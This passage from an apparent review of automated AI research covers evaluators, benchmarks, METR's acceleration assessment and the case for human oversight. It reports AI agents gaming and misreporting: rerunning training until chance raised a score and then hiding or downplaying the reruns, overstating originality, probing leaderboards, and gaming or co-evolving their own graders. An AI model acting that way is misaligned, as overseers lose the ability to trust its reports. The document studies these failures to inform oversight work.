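Learned scores, like validation scores, become less reliable as a system optimizes them. In experiments with reward models, true quality first rose as a system optimized the learned score, then fell.

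### Ranking the signals

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can drive self-improvement from most to least reliable.

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | They cover few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass the tests |
| Learned judges | Reward models, language models as judges | The judge may be incompetent, and systems can exploit it |
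| Self-assessment | A model's confidence, agreement among its own answers | It is the easiest to game |

They observe that systems near the top of this ranking have shown the strongest self-improvement, but describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for example, rely on the top two kinds of signal. Part of the pattern may come from measurement, since reliable checking also makes improvement easier to demonstrate.

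One experiment in the survey directly tested the bottom of the ranking. Models from three providers criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback, and new information per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make the revisions productive again.

Like the survey's two classifications, the ranking does not address whether the target is the right one. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody needs. Chen and colleagues use the term frame lock-in for a loop that keeps optimizing an objective no longer worth pursuing. Unlike other failures, such as outputs growing more alike, frame lock-in does not show up in the metrics the loop already tracks, so detecting it takes someone who can assess the loop from outside its own criteria.

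Chen and colleagues also split the choice of a research direction into two parts. The first, judging a proposed direction, resembles other evaluation, and researchers can test how well models do it. Twelve leading models consistently overestimated the soundness of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The second part, coming up with questions and noticing when one is no longer worth answering, does not appear in the ranking.

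### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. Each entry contains task agents (such as a coder), evaluators (such as a code reviewer), and a meta-agent that can edit all of them and itself. The only code the meta-agent cannot edit is the code that does the scoring and runs the search.

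The search proceeds in epochs:

1. The program freezes one reviewer, which grades the work of every coder until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the program tests new reviewers on the anchor. In the coding experiments, this is a set of proposed code changes that are already labeled as acceptable or not.
3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the highest anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the current reviewer stays.
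4. After a replacement, the program erases every record that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the results of automatic tests and the anchor scores.

Without the last step, a coder that a lenient reviewer had approved 90 times out of 100 could keep ranking above a better coder that only a strict reviewer had scored. Erasing records means scoring some work again, so the program doubles the number of evaluations between possible replacements. This limits the total number of records it reprocesses to twice the search budget.

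The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate of a reviewer's accuracy, set at the fifth percentile of the plausible values given its results so far. A reviewer right on 8 of 10 anchor cases gets about 0.53, while one right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. This makes it harder for a new reviewer to win by luck on a few cases.

### What a replacement can lose

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the whole anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the exact score. If the program picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

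$$
Q(e_{\text{new}}) \;\geq\; \max_{e} Q(e) - 2\eta \;\geq\; Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta
$$

where the maximum is over all the candidates, including the current evaluator. Suppose the error is at most 2 points and the current reviewer's exact score is 80. In the worst case, the program underestimates it at 78 and overestimates a challenger with an exact score of 76.1 at 78.1. The challenger wins, and the anchor score drops by 3.9 points. It can never drop by more than 4, because each of the two estimates can be off by at most 2. If the program tests every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and no replacement can lower the score.

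These losses don't have to add up over many replacements, since the formula compares the winner with the best of all candidates and a former reviewer can compete again. In one coding run, eight different reviewers held the position over 11 replacements, so some returned after being replaced.

The guarantee applies only to the anchor. It does not ensure that the human labels are right or that the anchor resembles the work the reviewer will evaluate. Repeated selection can also overfit the anchor, as it can any validation set.

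### Did the evolving reviewer help?

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Its best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a similar search with a fixed criterion. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% at the same reasoning effort without an evolved harness. But there were only 28 held-out tasks, so the gap between the two searches was two tasks (23 to 21), and each search was run only once. On Polyglot, which had 166 held-out tasks, the gap was three tasks (119 to 116), although the evolving system needed fewer tokens.

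It isn't clear that the reviewers' verdicts produced the gain on DeepSWE. The winning coder appeared after the third of the 11 replacements, and every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the benchmark's tests, which gave the search almost no useful information. The final reviewer accepted only 21% of the failing changes, but also just 35% of the correct ones. Work on the reviewer could instead have improved the coder directly, since most of the evolving system's accepted edits changed code that the two shared.

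The case for changing the criterion is stronger in scientific writing, where no program can score a paper. In a run with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so the score could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. That reviewer matched human accept-or-reject decisions in 78% of cases, compared with 91% in a run that allowed the reviewer to be replaced.

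Iacob and colleagues also found that the reviewer from the fixed-criterion search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, they collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This reward counted for a quarter of a new reviewer's score, and accuracy on human papers counted for the rest. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of those by the system's own writing agents. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, versus 88% for the more lenient reviewer.

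The researchers chose this correction themselves, and it could not have come from the anchor. The correction treats every AI-written paper in the collection as deserving rejection, although no human reviewer had read any of them. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

Evolving an agent and its evaluator together can also make the agent look better than it is. In Olympiad mathematics, a panel of three automatic graders gave the best evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 points and an existing system designed by people 4.07. One of the graders had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader's scores, the prover averaged 4.03 and the existing system 4.08.

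Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits how their evaluators can evolve. The evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and even a good anchor keeps them close to the judgments it already contains.

### Agents that build their own evaluators

People supplied the anchor and simple reviewers that the Red Queen system started with. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can build an entire evaluator. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own work and another $100 to try out its questions on four language models. It had to submit at least 100 questions on coding, professional work and reasoning, with the grading code and a weight for each question.

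The researchers then froze each evaluator and ran it on 13 models, nine of which the agent had been unable to test. They compared the results with 14 established benchmarks, including eight whose scores were hidden from the agent. For each pair of models, an evaluator scored one point if it ranked them in the same order as the benchmark and half a point for a tie.

An evaluator that gives every model the same score gets 50% by this measure. No evaluator could get more than 91%, because the benchmarks rank some pairs of models differently. The best agent-built evaluator, from Grok 4.7, reached 75%, about three-fifths of the way from 50% to 91%.

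For comparison, the researchers drew 120 public questions at random, with human-chosen quotas for each source. On the same models, only four of the eight agent-built evaluators with complete results ordered pairs of models better than this sample did. Seven of the eight came closer to the benchmarks than the sample on a measure that also counts the level of the scores. A ninth agent's evaluator ran out of budget before testing all the models.

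Some of the evaluators were tuned to the benchmarks their builders could see. Fable 5.1's evaluator matched the scores on the visible benchmarks best but came fourth on the hidden ones. Grok 4.7 searched for question weights that would reproduce the visible results, and six of its 20 questions on professional work ended up with 94% of the weight in that area. Three models scored 100% there, so the evaluator could not rank them against each other. Running Grok 4.7's evaluator on all the models cost under $9, compared with $109 for Fable 5.1's.

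Three of the models that built evaluators, including GPT-6 Astra, were also among the 13 models tested, so each of their evaluators graded the model that built it. The overall percentage is a poor way to detect favoritism, because each model appears in only 12 of the 78 possible pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested one attempt per agent, so the ranking of agents could easily change. The test also rewards agreement with benchmarks that people built and does not show whether an agent could build a good evaluator for a new goal.

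### A score that pointed the wrong way

In most automated systems, a person at least approves the evaluator before the search begins. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) replaces this approval with automatic checks. Given a research goal, one agent chooses an open problem and writes a program to verify solutions. Fixed code that the agents can't edit runs this verifier on examples with known results. A second agent then looks up the current record and tries to get invalid solutions past the verifier. After the search, a third agent, which has never seen the verifier, writes its own checker and uses it to test the best solution.

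Ganesan ran the full process three times at a total cost of about $27. In all three runs, the system tied the existing record and claimed no improvement. The checks caught an error in the first run, which searched for a large error-correcting code. The first agent had cited a record of 215 words, but the second found a public code with 223 and had the task corrected. Without that correction, the system could have rediscovered a known code and reported it as new.

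In the second run, the checks missed a serious mistake. The task was to find a sorting network for 31 inputs with as few comparators as possible. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list in order, and each comparator compares two entries and swaps them if necessary. The record was 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so for a network with x comparators the score was

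$$
\frac{x - 175}{186 - 175}
\quad \text{instead of} \quad
\frac{186 - x}{186 - 175}
$$

| Comparators | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (a standard design) | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The search did not find a valid network with 179 comparators, so the mistake did not change the outcome. If it had found one, the program would have scored it below the record, and the final report would have omitted it.

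The checks confirmed that the verifier counted comparators correctly and rejected invalid networks, but none tested whether a better network got a higher score. The second agent read the range as its author had intended and reported the record's score as 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this differed from the actual score but did not work out why. The criterion was constant and protected, but it was the opposite of what anyone wanted.

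People make this mistake too. Ganesan had reversed a score range in an earlier hardware project and caught it before the search began. He proposes having the fixed code check, before a search starts, that known better solutions score higher than known worse ones.

### Checking against the real game

An evaluator can also be a simulation of the real task. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a team of language-model agents that spent 20 days developing a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online game for eight people. The agents wrote a simulator of the game, created simulated opponents and trained a neural network against them. They also built exams, sets of simulated games for comparing versions of the player. The simulator, opponents and exams can all be wrong in ways that training exploits.

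AutoTavern therefore regularly tests new versions against people in the live game. Its agents replay those games in the simulator, look for differences and correct whatever caused them. This led to 184 fixes, including 35 to the simulator's rules and cards and 14 recalibrations of the opponents and exams. The live game works like an anchor, except that it supplies new results instead of a stored set of answers.

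The tenth version of the player came first in 24.2% of its simulated games, almost twice the previous version's 12.8%, but in the live game its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Technical failures in 18 of those games explain part of the drop. The agents also found that the player was weak in the early and middle parts of the game, which the exam had hidden. After they retrained it, its rating eventually rose to about 15,000, among the top 100 on its server.

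Live games are slow, and the player completed only 392 over two weeks of the project. Ma and Wang measured each version's results over 24,576 simulated games. The live results can reveal a large error in the simulation, but most choices between similar versions still depend on the simulator.

Agreement with the live game can also be misleading. At one point, the exam's results matched the live ones only because two errors canceled out. The simulated opponents were too strong late in the game, and the simulator exaggerated how much the player's own position improved. Comparing final placements could not have revealed either error.

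## Who replaces the criterion and who judges the results

AutoTavern kept its exams fixed while it trained a version of its player. When live games exposed an error in the exams, its agents changed them. Most criteria in machine learning also stay fixed during a run, and after some years someone decides that they no longer measure what people want and replaces them. Protecting a criterion from changes does not determine who can replace it. For example, a benchmark can stay unchanged on a protected server while the companies whose models it grades decide whether to keep using it.

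### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. By 2019 they had been testing networks on the same images for almost a decade, and many had tuned their settings on those images. Some of the progress could therefore have come from fitting those particular images better.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second test set the same way as the first. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original instructions for deciding which images showed, say, a particular dog breed. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

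If E is a network's measured error on a test set and D is its error on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind, the change from the old test set to the new one has three parts:

$$
E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(D_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{old}})}_{\text{tuning}} + \underbrace{(D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{new}})}_{\text{luck}}
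$$

The gap between the old and new scores has three parts. The first is how much years of tuning inflated the old score. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of images, and the third is random variation, which rarely exceeds one percentage point with 10,000 images.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the networks, however, hardly changed.

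| Network | Old images | New images | Rank, old | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On ImageNet, a network's accuracy on the new images was close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point lead on the old images became a lead of about eleven points on the new ones. Later networks lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to build on. PNASNet and NASNet, which both came from architecture search, kept their lead over older networks on the new images.

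Recht and colleagues offer a model of why the order stays the same. In it, each image has a difficulty and each network has a skill, and a network is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. Harder images then lower every network's accuracy by the same amount on a bell-curve scale. The four networks in the table fit this well, with drops of 0.31 to 0.36 standard deviations.

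Most of the drop probably came from how people had picked the images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. The versions differed only in the average share of workers who had agreed that an image belonged to its class. Compared with the original images, accuracy was 2.1 points higher when the share was 93%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 11.8 points lower at 73%, the version closest to the original. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The old test set was therefore valid for ranking networks but a poor predictor of their accuracy on new photographs.

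The experiment can't rule out overfitting that inflates every network's score equally, because that would leave the order and the slope unchanged. Ruling it out would take new images drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old ones, and nobody had set any aside.

### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, lets entrants submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but it bases the final ranking on data it keeps private. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson, which drew nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Its public results show a sharp peak that is missing from its private results.

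This seems to have been an exception. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues (2019), which found little evidence of substantial overfitting even though entrants repeatedly tested against the same public data.

One explanation comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which proposes a method for running leaderboards. The method releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the entrant's previous best, so entrants learn nothing from small lucky gains. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers in effect already follow this rule if they use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the last one. An agent that submits thousands of near-identical answers and studies every small change in the score does not follow it, as some of the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study demonstrated.

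### How SWE-bench wore out twice

ImageNet's ranking held up for about a decade, but benchmarks for AI agents have become outdated much faster. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench, the programming benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, to saturating it within two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code, went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation in fifteen months.

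SWE-bench gives a model a bug report and the code that contains the bug, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 it had experienced engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of the "medium" level of autonomy risk in OpenAI's safety framework, so the company was repairing a test that would help it decide how risky its own models were.

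Eighteen months later, OpenAI gave up on the repaired version too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

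That is about 82 flawed problems among the full 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best models were within three points of the highest score they could get fairly.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new option that the bug report didn't mention, and the model recalled the option from a later version of the software in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. The problems come from public code that companies use for training, so rising scores partly reflected what the models had already seen.

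OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder cases of the same problem. There is little reason to suspect that the decision was self-serving, since it also cast doubt on OpenAI's own results. The research organization Epoch AI did its own review and also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But no one was responsible for retiring the benchmark, and a developer who liked its score could have kept quoting it.

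### METR's longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. The measure works as long as some tasks are too hard for the best model. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

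METR therefore added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. They also say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

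Cost is part of the difficulty. An evaluator who times three people on each of 40 tasks that take 30 hours has to pay for 3,600 hours of skilled work, and at the current rate of AI progress the tasks might be too easy within months.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability is improving steadily.

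Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Performance on such work is also harder to measure, and METR has had to ask people to judge some of the new tasks.

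| Criterion | What went wrong | Who noticed | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's test images | Scores overstated accuracy on new photographs | Outside researchers | The same researchers built a second set |
| SWE-bench | Tests rejected correct fixes | OpenAI | OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified | Flawed tests remained, and models had seen solutions | OpenAI, with a separate review by Epoch AI | OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro |
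| METR's older tasks | The best models reached their limit | METR | METR added longer and more open-ended tasks |

A stalled score prompted the audit of SWE-bench Verified. The cause could have been the models or the tests, and people had to read the problems to find out which. GPT-5 helped by doing the questioning that exposed memorized solutions.

### Who sets the goals inside AI companies

People at the companies still hold the authority, although AI systems do most of the work. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic says that its staff set the goal but no longer need to specify the method, and that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals in both engineering and research.

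Claude does part of the judging of results at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it is merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the company's engineers had missed. One of Anthropic's main measures of its own progress is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, and a Claude judge decides which sessions count as successes. Anthropic reports that this rate reached 76% in May, up 50 points in six months. The increase is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact rate depends on a judge that shares a developer and much of its training with the system it grades.

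OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division, in which people set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gives an idea of how much checking the intern needs. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failing at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

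Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes whatever failed. A hundred tasks done by hand take 300 hours. With an agent that succeeds 25% of the time, they take 275 hours. At 46% they take 212, and at 79% they take 113. Someone who skipped the checks at 46% would save 50 hours of checking and 162 hours of repairs, but would accept 54 failures. As agents improve, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and skipping it becomes more tempting.

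Anthropic has met this problem already and describes it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$
\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}
$$

If human judgment takes 5% of a project's time and agents do the other 95% twenty times faster, the project runs about ten times faster, and judgment then takes about half of the total time. Even infinitely fast agents could make the project only twenty times faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that employees now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Once judgment is the bottleneck, a company can gain speed mainly by spending less time on it or by handing it to AI.

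Google DeepMind gave a more restrained account in October 2026, reporting no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, which is the share of lines AI wrote, not the share of changes made without a person.

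In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The lab had released stronger models between the two statements, so both may have been accurate at the time. They may also use different definitions of self-improvement, which could include or exclude AI that writes code under supervision.

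Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from AI companies' own data that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. He converted models' scores on a general capabilities index into METR-style horizons. At an 80% success rate, these were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion adds uncertainty, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But gaps this large are hard to attribute to the conversion alone, and they fit the idea that real research tasks are messier than tasks that end in a clean test.

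### An outside judge with most of the evidence redacted

These figures come from the companies they describe, with the main exception of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

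METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to METR, including those models may have lowered the estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

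METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

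Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public material, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That protects readers against hidden redactions, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

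The assessment also exposed a disagreement over the threshold of a twofold speedup. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

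The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is below 2. But no one can measure such a factor to within a few hundredths, and METR's own interval is more than one point wide. With so much uncertainty, whoever words the conclusion largely decides whether a model appears to have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and concludes from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

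Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected the measurements, judged the result and chose what to publish. METR could review that judgment only after the company had made it. Reviews can still have some influence. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Six months later, METR had access to the company's internal data. Mowshowitz considers this insufficient and suggests that Congress should see the unredacted version.

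### Choosing the next experiment

If AI systems were also good at judging research, people might hand that work over to them. Anthropic's next-step study, described earlier, is an early attempt to measure how well they do it.

A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion in 64% of the cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but it preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those where the researcher had chosen well. If a share p of a researcher's decisions are wrong turns and the rest are good choices, the judge would prefer the model in

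$$
0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1 - p)
$$

of all cases. This passes one half only when p exceeds 68%. On these numbers, a company that let the model decide everything would do worse unless its researchers were wrong about two-thirds of the time. A model that spoke up only when the researcher was going astray would be very useful, but someone would have to recognize those moments without knowing how the session ends.

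The comparison is biased toward the model because the judge could see that the researcher's path had led to a detour, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. The best model's rise from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 is more informative than either number, because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, avoids this problem by running the experiments. The model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent carries out the work, which separates the choice of experiment from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, so a result that took the expert 100 hours of computing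 would take the model about 43. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is evidence that part of research judgment is becoming automated. But people chose the eight tasks, so the test only covers choosing experiments for a given goal, not deciding which goals are worth having.

### Agents that had to invent something

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires agents to do more of the research process and has produced much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the setup. Agents received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method, and had to invent a method that improved on it without access to the internet. The researchers compared the agents' gain with that of SDPO, a recently published training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper.

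GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of that gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training considerably, and the figure falls to 15% after adjusting for this and counting only the legitimate part of the method. Even that part seems to have come from the model's existing knowledge of earlier methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also overstated how original their methods were. The researchers had to check every submission by hand. If a company had instead given a busy reviewer only the agents' own summaries, it would have received two false reports of success.

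Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the paper's method from memory, without crediting it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, so the models still had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The comparison is harder on the agents than it may seem, because the researchers chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method also fail. A fairer comparison would measure how often a skilled person with 3,000 GPU-hours matches a successful paper. The evaluation has also covered only one paper so far. Its most serious finding doesn't depend on the comparison, because an agent that hides its reruns misleads people regardless of what a human researcher would have achieved.

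TasteVal and InnovationEval test different kinds of task, so their headline results conflict less than they seem to. In TasteVal, a separate agent runs the experiments and the goal allows steady progress. In InnovationEval, one agent has to find an idea, make it work and report honestly whether it worked. Models can be better than experts at the first kind of task and still be unreliable at the second.

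### Designing the test

Writing a new criterion is the task closest to replacing one. The agents in EvalResearchBench could build evaluators that ranked models roughly as established benchmarks do, but they had some of those benchmarks to imitate. In a more open task, METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

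METR's researchers are good judges of what METR needs, though they may be demanding. A score of zero would be easier to interpret if we also knew how many useful designs the same staff would find among proposals by capable people outside METR.

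## From the track record to oversight: the argument premise by premise

People may still be better than models at designing tests, but that doesn't mean they will keep designing them. The history of automated design supports an argument that they can.

### The hopeful argument

1. Each time machine learning automated part of its own design, people kept the criterion that decided which results counted as better.
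2. Their reasons for keeping it will last. A search can't work without a signal that tells it what is better, and the people who run the search own its aim.
3. Automated AI research resembles the earlier cases in the respects that matter. It is another search, with a larger search space.
4. Oversight is the same kind of thing as an outer criterion, because people apply a standard to what a system produces and keep what passes.

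If all this is true, people can keep their oversight while AI systems do the research. In the strongest form of the argument, some criteria will be wrong and some agents will cheat, but people will be able to notice and fix these problems. The conclusion is only that people can keep oversight, so some companies may still choose not to.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler defended much of this before language models could do research. He distinguishes three ways for people to be involved. In participation, they act inside the research loop and may slow it down. In guidance, they set objectives and assess results. In monitoring, they watch the flow of information, the use of resources, the abilities of new components and the like, so that they can step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so a company can drop participation to gain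 speed and keep the other two, as already happens in the hospital's tumor search.

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler later described AutoML, architecture search and today's language models as parts of one long process. In his account, AI improves AI through many specialized tools that people connect and direct, whereas the older picture was of a single system that rewrites itself. If he is right, the record of those tools is a reasonable guide to what comes next.

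### What people kept

The table applies the four senses of "fixed" to the criteria of 15 systems, roughly from oldest to newest.

| System | Constant | Protected | Human-set | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Yes | Only after Lenat closed off some code | Yes | Not while H59 faked its credits |
| Zoph and Le's architecture search | Yes | Yes | Yes | For finding networks, not for ranking search methods |
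| Learned discount factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | More so after researchers changed the reference factor |
| Auto-sklearn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, less so with little data |
| VeLO | Yes | Yes | Yes | On tasks like those in its training |
| FunSearch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eureka | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since people preferred a safer gait |
| AlphaEvolve | Within each run | Yes | Yes | Mostly, after people revised it between runs |
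| Darwin Gödel Machine, hallucination test | Yes | No | Yes | Not for the top scorer |
| ASI-Arch | The formula, not the judge's influence | Against known kinds of leak | Except the judge's third of the score | Partly |
| Autoresearch | Yes | By instruction | Yes | For five-minute runs |
| AIDE² | Almost | Almost | Yes | Mostly |
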